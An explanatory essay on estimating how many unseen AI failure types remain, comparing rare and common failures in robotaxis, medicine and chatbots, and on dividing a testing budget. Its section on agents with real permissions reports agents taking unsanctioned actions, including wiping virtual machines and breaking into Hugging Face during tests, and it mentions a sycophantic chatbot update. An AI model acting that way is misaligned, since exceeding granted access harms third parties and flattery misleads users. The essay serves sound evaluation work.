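The formula comes from comparing how often a type should appear zero, one and two times. Suppose a type appears λ times on average in a sample of this size. The chance that it is missing is about e^(−λ), that it appears once is about λe^(−λ), and that it appears twice is about λ²e^(−λ)/2. Adding these up over all types gives the expected values of f₀ (the number of unseen types), f₁ and f₂. For these expected values, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that f₁² is at most 2f₀f₂, so f₀ is at least f₁²/(2f₂).

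The two sides are equal only if every type is equally common. In practice some types are much rarer than others, and the true number of types can be far above the minimum. The missing 4% of failures could be 20 types that each account for 0.2%, or 2,000 types that each account for 0.002%.

### What happened in software fuzzing

A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of partly random inputs to other software to make it crash. It is hard to know when to stop fuzzing, because a week without a crash doesn't prove that there are no bugs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts the methods of ecologists, who use the Good–Turing and Chao1 estimators to estimate how many species a survey has missed. It treats each input as an animal and the path the input takes through the code as its species.

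He ran a popular fuzzer called AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, which web browsers use to read images. The table shows the first day.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

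AFL's screen showed how many paths it had found and how long ago it had found the last one, but not how many were left. After 24 hours, the last new path was only 31 seconds old, so a tester might have decided to keep going, but the estimates suggested that the next one would take about 15 minutes. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths.

The estimates of the total were less steady than they appear in the table. The 12-hour figures give an estimate of about 6,370 paths, 18% more than the estimate at the end of the week. The 24-hour figures give about 5,200, fewer than AFL later found. Chao1 should give a minimum, so the high estimate is more surprising than the low one. A likely reason is that AFL doesn't sample at random. When an input reaches a new path, AFL keeps that input and makes further changes to it, so a path that is rare at first may soon become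 common.

AFL found no crashes in libjpeg-turbo. Since the first crash would count as a new species, the chance of a crash on the next input should be no higher than the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new species, about 0.8 in a million after a day. If the inputs had been a random sample, the rule of three would have given a tighter limit, about 0.024 in a million. Good–Turing is more useful when testers can't say in advance what they are looking for.

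Böhme also used a formula that predicts how many new types further testing will reveal. With m more observations, the expected number is

f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁/(nf₀ + f₁))^m]

If the booking company has 20 unseen types, another 500 random failures should reveal about 13 of them, and the 500 after that about 5. Ecologists normally recommend predicting no further than twice the original sample size. Even short-range predictions can miss a sudden jump. Ten minutes into one run, the method forecast that AFL would cover 71.7% of the program's statements after 15 minutes, but AFL covered 83.3%.

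New bugs also take more and more computing power to find. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied almost 300 programs and found that each additional bug required multiplying the computing power by a roughly constant factor, whereas doubling the number of machines was enough to find the same bugs in half the time. They give the example of a company that has stopped finding bugs on 25,000 machines, then finds five critical ones in a month by using 100 times as many. After the company fixes those five, an attacker running the same fuzzer on 250 million machines, another hundredfold increase, would find at most five more.

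They simulated the larger fleets by shortening the times in records of real runs, as if the machines had worked together perfectly, so real fleets would take longer.

The pattern makes sense if bugs vary widely in rarity. A bug that one input in 1,000 triggers takes about 1,000 inputs to find. Suppose two bugs are between one-in-1,000 and one-in-2,000 events, two more are between one-in-2,000 and one-in-4,000 events, and so on. Each doubling of the number of inputs then reveals about two more bugs. A developer who has reached that stage may do better with a different kind of search, for which the remaining bugs might not be rare. (Good–Turing estimates can also help testers choose which of several searches to run next.)

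### Counting the failures of language models

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses the same estimators to study how many distinct meanings a model's answers could have, and *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses them to study what models know but haven't shown. More recently, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops upper bounds on the probability of an unseen type of failure. The bounds are meant to hold throughout testing with 95% confidence, so a developer can check them as results come in.

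*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies 3,211 failed runs from groups of cooperating agents into 6 broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 specific types. Random samples of 50 runs contained all the broad and narrower categories and 81% of the specific types. Samples of 500 contained 95% of the specific types, and samples of 2,000 contained 99%. Sycophancy and refusing to revise a position were among the slowest types to appear.

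A few dozen failures may therefore be enough for a rough overview of the failure types. But the list of 26 types came from the full set, so the result doesn't show that the next 3,000 runs would contain no new types.

*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) assumes that within one area of use, every tenfold increase in the number of failures adds about the same number of new types, but acknowledges that nobody has yet tested this directly. In the multi-agent data, the discovery of new types slowed faster than that. Going from 50 runs to 500 added about four specific types, and going from 200 to 2,000 added about two. This is weak evidence against the assumption, since the list has only 26 types and the number found must therefore level off.

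### Guided searches and the choice of types

Good–Turing and Chao1 assume that testers draw failures at random. A guided search breaks that assumption and can push the estimate in either direction. Suppose a red team finds a known fault with group reservations and adds 500 variations of it to the company's 500 random failures. The estimate falls from 20/500, or 4%, to 20/1,000, or 2%, although nobody has learned anything about the unseen types. A search that discards anything similar to its earlier finds will instead push the estimate close to 100%, however few types remain, because almost every failure it keeps will be a singleton.

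At best, an estimate from a guided search describes what the same search would find if it continued. Böhme says that his statistical claims all hold only for inputs that AFL can generate. The booking company should therefore calculate its 4% from random failures alone and list the red team's finds separately. Even then, the estimate covers only failures that the company's judge can recognise and its current customers can cause.

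The result also depends on what counts as a type. The table shows three ways to sort the same 500 failures. The numbers in the first and last rows are invented.

| How testers sort the failures | Types | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance the next is new | Minimum total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0.4% | 14 |
| As before | 60 | 20 | 10 | 4% | 80 |
| Finely | 180 | 90 | 30 | 18% | 315 |

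Real studies differ by at least as much. The multi-agent study has 26 specific types for 3,211 failures, about 123 failures per type. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes 536 failure modes based on 1,244 failures, about 2.3 per mode. The two studies tested different agents on different tasks, but much of the gap probably comes from how finely they sorted failures. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) shows this effect in a single dataset, though the items it counts are not failures. When items had to share at least half of their words to count as the same type, almost every item was a new type and the number of types seemed unlimited. When sharing a quarter was enough, Chao1 gave totals of about 191 types for one task and 550 for another.

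Software can make the sorting consistent. One version of the method in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* needs no list of failure types in advance. It turns a description of each failure into a list of numbers and counts the failure as new unless it is close enough to an earlier one. The bounds still held in the paper's experiments. But someone must choose what "close enough" means, and that choice determines which row of the table applies. A practical rule for developers is to treat two failures as the same type if one repair would fix both.

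Mislabelled failures distort these estimates especially because they tend to be singletons. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) examines rules that stop sampling once the types seen so far account for a target share of the total. If 2% of observations are errors that look like new types, a rule with a 98% target will never stop. Suppose 15 of the 20 singletons in the booking company's sample are good outputs that the judge wrongly flagged. Removing them lowers the estimated chance of a new type from 4% to about 1%, and the estimated minimum number of types from 80 to about 46. A person could check all 20 singletons in an afternoon.

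## Where do rare failures do the most harm?

In the booking example, wrongful cancellations accounted for most of the estimated harm because the company assumed that each one was a thousand times as bad as a failed lookup. In a few fields, people can use real figures instead of such assumptions.

### What makes a rare failure matter

The expected harm calculated for the booking agent left out the chance that someone catches a mistake before it does damage. If c is that chance, then

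expected harm = requests × failure rate × (1 − c) × severity

If the company delays every cancellation by a day and customers catch 99% of the wrongful ones, the 50 failures a month do about 500 units of harm instead of 50,000. That is far less than the harm from failed lookups (9,000) or mishandled booking changes (19,800). But catching a mistake helps only if someone can still undo it. If the agent cancels immediately and the hotel keeps the deposit, c is close to zero however alert the customer is.

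Failures can also do more harm when they happen together, as they tend to with copies of the same system. Suppose the 50 wrongful cancellations a month arrive one or two a day, and staff can rescue up to five trips a day. Nearly everyone gets their trip back. Now suppose the agent handles cancellations perfectly except on 18 days a year, when a faulty update makes it get all of them wrong. It still makes about 600 mistakes a year, an average failure rate of 5%, but they arrive at about 33 a day, so staff can rescue only about 90 of the 600 trips.

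### Driverless cars

The best records come from driverless taxis. By June 2026, Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It estimates that it had 841 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, it estimates 55 fewer, a reduction of 95%. Those figures imply about three such crashes for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. A count as small as three could be partly luck, but even if Waymo should have expected nine, its rate would be about 85% below the human one.

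Waymo made these calculations itself. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own comparison using about 50 million of Waymo's miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though this figure is based on few crashes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that driverless taxis often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt, and that Waymo did not use freeways during the study. Human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes on freeways.

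Deaths are harder to compare because Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately, as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) notes. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. *Data* (2026), an Arizona news article, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind, fell, and died after another car struck him. The Waymo may have done nothing wrong, but the death should count in this comparison because the human figures also include blameless drivers. With one death, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with a rate of 1.09 for human drivers.

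### The curse of rarity

Engineers also need failures to learn from, and a safer car provides fewer of them. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, call this the curse of rarity. In their view, the problem is hard because dangerous moments are very rare and can come about in a huge number of ways, so most driving data contains almost no information about them. They think the term "long tail" puts the emphasis in the wrong place, because the exact shape of the distribution isn't essential.

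Their argument is mathematically simple. A neural network learns by averaging correction signals from many examples. Let Y be the signal from one example and ρ the share of examples that are dangerous. If the ordinary examples contribute nothing on average, an engineer can replace their signals with zero without changing the average of Y. If ordinary signals are also typically as large as dangerous ones, this replacement multiplies the average of Y² by ρ and reduces the variance by at least the same factor. With one dangerous example in a million, keeping the ordinary signals would take at least a million times as many examples to get an equally precise average.

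Liu and Feng say that the assumption about the size of the signals holds best at the start of training, so the factor of a million may not hold later in training. Someone also has to identify the dangerous moments. In an earlier draft, Liu and Feng (2022) warned that a car needs examples of near misses as well as crashes to learn which manoeuvres avoid a crash.

Waymo's record supports the argument but also shows its limits. Three serious crashes in 271 million miles is about one per 90 million. At the fleet's pace of over 4 million miles a week, there would be one about every five months, which is far too slow for engineers to learn from. But Waymo has now driven the hundreds of millions of miles that Liu and Feng called impractical for evaluating safety. It did most of that driving with the public on board or on the road around it, so much of the evidence came after the decision to release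 the cars.

### Rare failures or rare conditions

Waymo has recalled its cars several times for behaviour that injured few people or none. (A recall here usually means a software update, since Waymo owns the cars.)

| Condition | Recall filed | Cars | Known events | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 police citations | No collisions |
| Flooded fast roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | One led to the recall | Empty car swept away |
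| Freeway construction zones | July 2026 | 3,871 | 13 listed | None listed |
| Closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 | No collisions |
| Police directing traffic | November 2026 | 4,488 | One collision | One collision |

The school-bus failure shows how a rare problem can start in every car at once. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the cars had long had a feature to keep them from blocking buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly calculated that they were in its way, and drove past while the bus's lights were still flashing.

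Waymo's citations for illegally passing stopped school buses were rare per mile. The fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, so 12 citations in roughly eight weeks is one per 1.3 million miles. But almost none of those miles involved a stopped school bus. If a car met one every 10,000 miles (an invented figure), the fleet met about 1,600 and illegally passed at least 12, or 0.75%. The true share was probably higher, because police don't see every violation. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Austin's school district alone documented 19 illegal passes, one of them while a student was still in the road. Nobody has published the number of school buses that the cars handled correctly, so outsiders can't calculate the failure rate per stopped bus, which matters more than the rate per mile.

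Waymo finished updating the cars in November 2025. A year later, the regulator began investigating whether the update had worked, because most of the violations it knew of happened after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

Construction zones seem to be another rare condition in which failure is fairly common. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists five Waymo cars that drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix on one day in April, and seven that entered lanes under construction around San Francisco on one day in May. The seven failures in one day probably weren't independent. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and returned to freeways in June. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports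 that eight more cars entered closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, after a further restriction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred the cars from its freeways and Waymo stopped using freeways across the country.

None of the 11 autumn events injured anyone, but the sample is small. By the same reasoning as in the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the chance of injury per event is about 24%, so these events could still pose a serious risk to road workers. Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes can't be used to estimate this risk because it excludes freeways.

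In April 2026, a Waymo in San Antonio drove into a flooded road and the water swept it into a creek, where crews recovered it four days later, according to WSOC-TV's *Recall alert* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane on a faster road. The car happened to be empty, but the same software error could have killed a passenger, so this outcome is a poor measure of the error's severity.

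Some conditions can make many cars fail at the same time. During power outages in December 2025, driverless taxis in San Francisco stopped in traffic and caused gridlock, as IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) recounts. Dozens of stopped cars can block an ambulance. But because the cars share software, one good repair can be applied to all of them, which isn't possible with human drivers. Waymo took 12 days to update its whole fleet after the school-bus failure.

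### Medicine

A medical test set can contain many cases of a disease but few of the cases that doctors most need help with. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) called this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. One of their examples is a model that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Overall, the model had a 0.87 chance of scoring a random X-ray with a collapsed lung higher than a random one without, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

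However, most of the patients with collapsed lungs already had a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The model scored 0.94 on X-rays with a drain and 0.77 on those without one. It had probably learned in part to recognise the treatment. A hospital would want the model for undiagnosed patients, who don't have drains. The failure would be common among those patients, and it looked rare only because the test set had so many treated ones.

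The researchers suggested that doctors label important subgroups in advance, look for patterns in a model's errors, or use software to group similar images. Labeling in advance works only for subgroups that somebody thinks of, and the software separated some of the known subgroups better than others.

Later studies of language models found medical errors that were not rare. *First, Do NOHARM* (Wu et al., 2025) tested 31 models on 100 real cases in which a family doctor had asked a specialist for advice. The models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22% of cases. About three-quarters of the errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test that the patient needed, which a judge that looks only for dangerous statements would miss. The 22% figure measures potential harm, since no patient acted on the advice and a doctor might well have caught the errors.

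*Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) found that language models given a full description of a medical case named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. When 1,298 members of the public used the same models to work through such cases, the participants named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used whatever they normally would. Some left out symptoms, and others didn't pick up on correct suggestions. The models are old now, and newer ones may ask better questions. Still, a developer that tested only complete, tidy descriptions would have wrongly concluded that these failures were rare, because users seldom write such descriptions.

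### Mental health

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is roughly 1.2 million people a week. The share of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts is smaller, at 0.05%, because people in crisis also ask about other things.

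The estimate shows that about 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal thinking could get a harmful answer from ChatGPT each week. It doesn't show that ChatGPT caused those thoughts, which are common. In a US government survey for 2023, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If ChatGPT gave a harmful answer to one in 100 of the 1.2 million users, 12,000 people a week would receive one. Many would be alone at the time, with nobody else to notice, and suicide is irreversible.

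The number of people who get a harmful answer is much less certain, because OpenAI's published error rates for self-harm come from deliberately hard conversations. Experts also disagree about what a good answer is. Some of the more than 170 clinicians who helped OpenAI graded over 1,800 responses, and they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. When experts differ on about a quarter of the answers, a judge trained to copy them can't measure a failure rate of 1% with much confidence.

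OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. Because a person in distress may talk for hours, a test made of single messages would miss the conversations in which the safeguards are weakest, and would understate how often they fail for the people at most risk. OpenAI has since added long conversations to its tests and reported that GPT-5 handled over 95% of the difficult ones as intended.

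Even if we knew the exact failure rate, we wouldn't know how much harm each failure does. A cold reply that makes no difference to one person might matter a great deal to another, and OpenAI seldom learns what happened after the conversation ended. Lawsuits by bereaved families can establish a lot about one death, but not how many others there were or how many people a kind answer helped.

The same OpenAI announcement estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That is the same share as show signs of suicide risk, though the two groups may overlap. Spending less time with friends because of such an attachment is much less severe than suicide, but it can last for years without anybody reporting it as an incident.

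### Agents with real permissions

The permissions an operator grants an agent, such as deleting files or sending money, limit how severe a failure can be. If OpenAI's coding agent had needed a second approval before wiping virtual machines, a person could have stopped it from wiping the wrong ones. The operator therefore controls two terms in the formula for harm, severity and the chance of catching the mistake, even when nobody can measure the failure rate.

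In 2026, several agents under test reached systems outside the test. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. This harm happened during testing, which companies often treat as the safe stage before real use. If an agent in a test can reach the outside world, its test runs should count as chances for a rare failure to do harm.

Were these failures rare? The UK AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. That is 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15%, and the rate was far higher for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's recreation of the Hugging Face break-in. Under those conditions, unsanctioned actions were fairly common. In real use the rate also depends on how often the conditions occur:

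rate in use = share of jobs with the condition × failure rate under the condition

If one job in 10,000 resembles the Institute's tests, an 8% failure rate means one unsanctioned action in about 120,000 jobs. If one in 100 does, the same failure rate means one in about 1,200. Nobody outside the companies knows which share is closer to the truth. Very little office work may resemble the security tests, which ask an agent to attack something. But people do give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible with the access the agents have, as in most of Anthropic's sandbox scenarios.

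Unsanctioned actions also aren't always harmful. They include both reading a file in the wrong folder and breaking into another company. An average over both shows how often an agent disregards its limits, but gives little information about damage. Developers should report the severity of each of the ten unsanctioned actions as well as the total.

### The case for worrying about common failures

Waymo's crash data is good evidence that common failures can do most of the harm. Its cars had about 183 injury crashes over the 271 million miles, and 88 of these were rear-end crashes between two vehicles. The Waymo was probably the one in front in most of them, since *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS comparison, found that Waymo's rate of hitting other cars from behind was 91% lower than for human drivers, while its rate of being hit from behind was only 40% lower. The five recalls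 in the table involved one known collision in total. An engineer who wanted to prevent the most injuries would closely study how the cars brake in ordinary traffic before working on floods.

Ordinary conditions can matter too. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, found that automated vehicles crashed less than human-driven ones in most comparable situations, but more often at dawn or dusk and when turning, which every car does many times a day.

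Chatbots have the same problem. The flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update did little damage in most conversations, but it reached a great many people. In the booking example, a wrong departure time counts as one unit of harm, so a thousand of them do as much harm as one lost holiday.

Incident databases tend to miss failures that don't make the news. The AI Incident Database relies heavily on news reports, so a failure is usually recorded only if somebody notices it, connects it to AI and finds it interesting. Suppose a system causes 10,000 mild failures, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of being reported, and ten dramatic ones, each with a one-in-two chance. The database will contain about one mild failure and five dramatic ones. Yet even if each dramatic failure does 100 times as much harm as a mild one, the mild ones do ten times as much harm in total. Severe failures also go unrecorded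 when nobody connects them to AI. For example, if a model overlooks a tumour and the patient dies, the death looks like the result of the cancer.

Compulsory reporting has a different bias. US companies with automated cars have to report crashes to the regulator, and until 2025 these included minor scrapes that human drivers would not usually report. IIHS examined 736 crashes on public roads and judged that people would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. A California State Assembly paper gives a total of 927 reported crashes in 12 months but does not sort them by severity, so the total is almost useless for comparing the cars with human drivers.

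Jacobs calculates in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* that Tesla's taxis in Austin had nine crashes in about 500,000 miles, or one per 55,000. Human drivers have about one per 200,000, even after a correction for unreported crashes. But if only 22% of Tesla's crashes were serious enough to count, there would be about two, or one per 250,000 miles, which is no worse than human drivers. The 22% comes from other companies under older rules, so it may well be too low for Tesla. Each taxi also had a safety monitor who could intervene, so the record makes the software look safer than it is. Tesla redacted most of the details, and nine crashes are too few to show whether its taxis crash more often than human drivers.

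The same caution applies to Tesla's newer Cybercab, which had eight crashes in its first two months, according to Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that the four crashes on driverless taxi trips happened at about 5 miles per hour or less, and that both crashes with injuries happened during faster tests with a driver. The total of eight includes both the low-speed crashes and the ones with injuries.

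Crash records also leave out dangerous events that don't end in a crash. According to the Arizona article, federal data showed no Waymo incidents in Phoenix related to freeway construction, but the recall report lists six cars that drove into construction zones there in April. Both can be true, because the six cars may not have hit anything.

### Where the data can decide

Of the four fields, only driving has public data that can show whether rare or common failures do more harm, and so far they show this only for injuries in Waymo crashes on city streets, where common crashes do more harm. The question remains open for deaths and for freeways, where one car entering a work zone at speed could kill several people. Other companies could help answer it by publishing their driverless mileage, as Waymo does voluntarily.

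Medical imaging could soon have the data to show which failures do the most harm, because a biopsy or a later scan often reveals whether the model was right. A hospital that keeps these records can compare missed cases by subgroup and severity. For medical advice from chatbots, researchers have test cases but very little data on what happened to patients. The available studies suggest that common omissions deserve at least as much attention as spectacular errors, though they can't show how many patients either kind has hurt.

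For agents, the companies already have much of the data they need to compare the harm from common and rare failures. Their logs record how many jobs the agents did, what permissions they had and what actions they took, and reviewers could estimate the cost of the damage. Outsiders have only test results and a few disclosed incidents, which is too little to tell whether a thousand small mistakes do more damage than one break-in.

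In mental health, OpenAI can estimate how many people are at risk and how often its judge rates an answer as poor, but nobody can yet measure how much an answer changes what a person does next. More estimates of the same kind won't settle whether rare or common failures do more harm. Until someone can measure that effect, developers have to choose how much weight to give very rare deaths against much more common loneliness.

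## How should a fixed testing budget be divided?

The booking company can run 1,000 tests. It could draw them at random from real requests, or it could decide beforehand how many lookups, booking changes and cancellations to test. Software engineers debated a similar choice in the 1980s and 1990s, between random testing and partition testing, in which a tester divides all possible inputs into non-overlapping groups and takes some tests from each.

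### Random tests or slices

*An Evaluation of Random Testing* (Duran and Ntafos, 1984) compared partition testing with random testing by simulation and found almost no difference, even though partition testing uses what engineers know about a program and makes sure that every feature gets a test. Duran and Ntafos ran one test in each of 25 or 50 slices. In about one slice in 50, tests failed nearly every time, and in the rest they failed less than 5% of the time.

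Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, suspected that those settings were special and tried many others. Random testing was still at least 80% as likely to find a failure as testing by slice. With the original settings, 32 random tests did as well as 25 tests in 25 slices, so using slices was worthwhile only if defining them took less effort than running seven more tests.

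A simple calculation shows why the difference is so small. If a system fails on 1% of inputs, 100 random tests have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding a failure. Suppose all the failures are in one half of the inputs, so the system fails on 2% of that half.

| Tests in the bad half | Tests in the good half | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 18% |
| 50 | 50 | 64% |
| 90 | 10 | 84% |

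Splitting the budget evenly does not meaningfully improve on random testing. An uneven split can do much better or much worse, depending on whether the tester gave more tests to the half where failures are more common. Dividing the inputs into slices helps most when it isolates the failures. If one slice contains all the failures and nothing else, and makes up 1% of the inputs, a single test from that slice is certain to find a failure, while 100 tests drawn at random from all inputs have a 63% chance of finding one.

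Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, review a proof that one kind of split is never worse than random testing, wherever the failures are. It gives each slice tests in proportion to its size. Let wᵢ be the share of inputs in slice i and θᵢ its failure rate. With n tests in total, the chance of missing every failure is

proportional split: [(1 − θ₁)^w₁ × (1 − θ₂)^w₂ × …]ⁿ

random testing: [w₁(1 − θ₁) + w₂(1 − θ₂) + …]ⁿ

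The first bracket is a weighted geometric mean of the slices' pass rates, and the second is their weighted arithmetic mean. A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so the proportional split is never more likely than random testing to miss every failure. No other split guarantees this, because every other split gives some slice less than its share of tests. If all the failures are in that slice and they are rare, random testing is more likely to find one.

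For the booking company, the safe split is 900 lookups, 99 booking changes and one cancellation. But the guarantee only covers finding at least one failure of any kind, and nearly any split of 1,000 tests will do that because the agent fails on 1.1% of requests. Chen and colleagues recommend proportional testing to testers who know nothing about where the failures are and want to avoid a very bad result, but they don't claim it is the best method.

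The company does know something, and Hamlet and Taylor found that this matters. When they made the most failure-prone slices the ones that random inputs seldom reach, random testing fell from 90% to 77% as effective as partition testing. They concluded that slices pay off when testers build them around failures they expect, and that testers need such slices to look for catastrophic failures, which may otherwise show up only in use. They also warned that passing these tests is no evidence of everyday reliability. (The dispute didn't end there. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998), from Bell Labs, argues that some of the earlier conclusions against partition testing were wrong.)

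### The best split for a measurement

For estimation there is an exact answer, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. Suppose slice h has a known share Wₕ of requests and a failure rate pₕ. A single test there is a pass or a failure, with standard deviation σₕ = √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)). The tester runs nₕ tests in each slice, multiplies each slice's observed failure rate by its share, and adds up the results. The variance of this estimate is

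W₁²σ₁²/n₁ + W₂²σ₂²/n₂ + …

One more test in slice h lowers the variance by about Wₕ²σₕ²/nₕ². If that reduction were larger in one slice than in another, the tester could improve the estimate by moving a test from the second to the first. In the best split the reductions are therefore equal, which means that Wₕσₕ/nₕ is the same everywhere:

nₕ is proportional to Wₕσₕ

Neyman allocation gives each slice a number of tests proportional to Wₕσₕ, where Wₕ is the slice's share of use and σₕ is the standard deviation of its test results. To estimate harm instead of the failure rate, the tester multiplies each Wₕσₕ by the severity of a failure in that slice. If tests cost more in some slices than in others, the tester also divides by the square root of the cost per test, so a slice where tests cost four times as much gets half as many tests as an otherwise identical slice.

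| | Lookups | Booking changes | Cancellations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests (W) | 0.9 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| Standard deviation (σ) | 0.0995 | 0.14 | 0.218 |
| W × σ | 0.0895 | 0.0139 | 0.0002 |
| Severity | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| W × σ × severity | 0.0895 | 0.139 | 0.218 |

Out of 1,000 tests, the third row gives 864 lookups, 134 booking changes and 2 cancellations. The last row gives about 200 lookups, 310 booking changes and 490 cancellations. The next table compares these two splits with two simpler ones. Its errors are standard errors, and the true values are a failure rate of 1.1% and 78,800 units of harm a month.

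| Split | Lookups | Changes | Cancellations | Error in failure rate (points) | Error in monthly harm (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to use | 900 | 99 | 1 | 0.33 | 218,000 |
| Best for failure rate | 864 | 134 | 2 | 0.33 | 155,000 |
| Equal | 333 | 333 | 334 | 0.50 | 15,000 |
| Best for harm | 200 | 310 | 490 | 0.64 | 14,000 |

If the company wants only the failure rate, Neyman's formula gains it almost nothing over a proportional split. If it wants to know the harm, a proportional split is useless, with an error nearly three times the true value. The best split for harm brings the error down to 18% of the true value but makes the failure rate about half as precise. An equal split does nearly as well on harm, without any formula. (All of these splits run each test prompt once, which is the best choice for an average as long as new prompts cost no more than repeats.)

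### Guessing before testing

The formula requires the standard deviations, which depend on the failure rates the company is trying to measure, so the company has to guess those rates first. Rough guesses are good enough. If cancellations failed 5% of the time but the company guessed 0.5%, it would run 300 tests on lookups, 464 on changes and 236 on cancellations. The error in its estimate of monthly harm would be about 16,400 units, compared with 14,100 for the ideal split. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided that the company sets the number of tests for each slice in advance and gives every slice at least one.

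The severity figures need more justification. If a wrongful cancellation does 100 units of harm instead of 1,000, the best split changes to about 358, 555 and 87, which moves about 400 of the 1,000 tests away from cancellations.

Guessing a failure rate of zero can leave a slice with no further tests. Suppose the company runs a pilot of 20 tests in each slice. There is a 36% chance that all 20 cancellations pass. If the company then guesses that cancellations never fail, their standard deviation is also zero, and the formula gives them no more tests. A common remedy is to add one imaginary failure and one imaginary pass to each pilot. Twenty passes then give a guess of 1/22, or 4.5%, and cancellations still get a large share of the tests.

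Stopping after a pilot with no failures would also bias the result. Suppose the company runs 200 more cancellation tests if the pilot contains a failure and none if it doesn't, then pools all the results. Its estimate will be zero 36% of the time and close to 5% otherwise, for an average of about 3.4%. The company can avoid this bias by using the pilot only for planning and the later tests for the estimate.

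### Active testing

Developers can also base the guesses on a cheaper model. In active testing, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2021, a tester uses a second model, the surrogate, to predict which questions the target model is likely to get wrong. People label more of the target's answers to those questions, and the tester weights the results to correct for the uneven selection. The aim is to estimate the average accurately with fewer labels, which matters when each label takes a specialist an hour.

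Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, report that this approach fails when a model writes a full answer instead of picking a category. They adapted it in two ways, and neither version beat random selection. They attribute this to the weights, because when the surrogate is confident about a question that is hard for the target, the tester rarely picks that question and gives it a huge weight when it is picked. Importance sampling has the same weakness.

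Their replacement gives the same weight to every question in a slice, as follows.

1. The surrogate answers every question ten times.
2. Software groups the ten answers by meaning and calculates their semantic entropy, which is zero if they all mean the same thing and rises as they disagree.
3. Questions with zero entropy form one slice, and the tester sorts the rest by entropy into four slices of equal size.
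4. Each slice gets labels in proportion to N × (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75), where N is the number of questions and p is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one.

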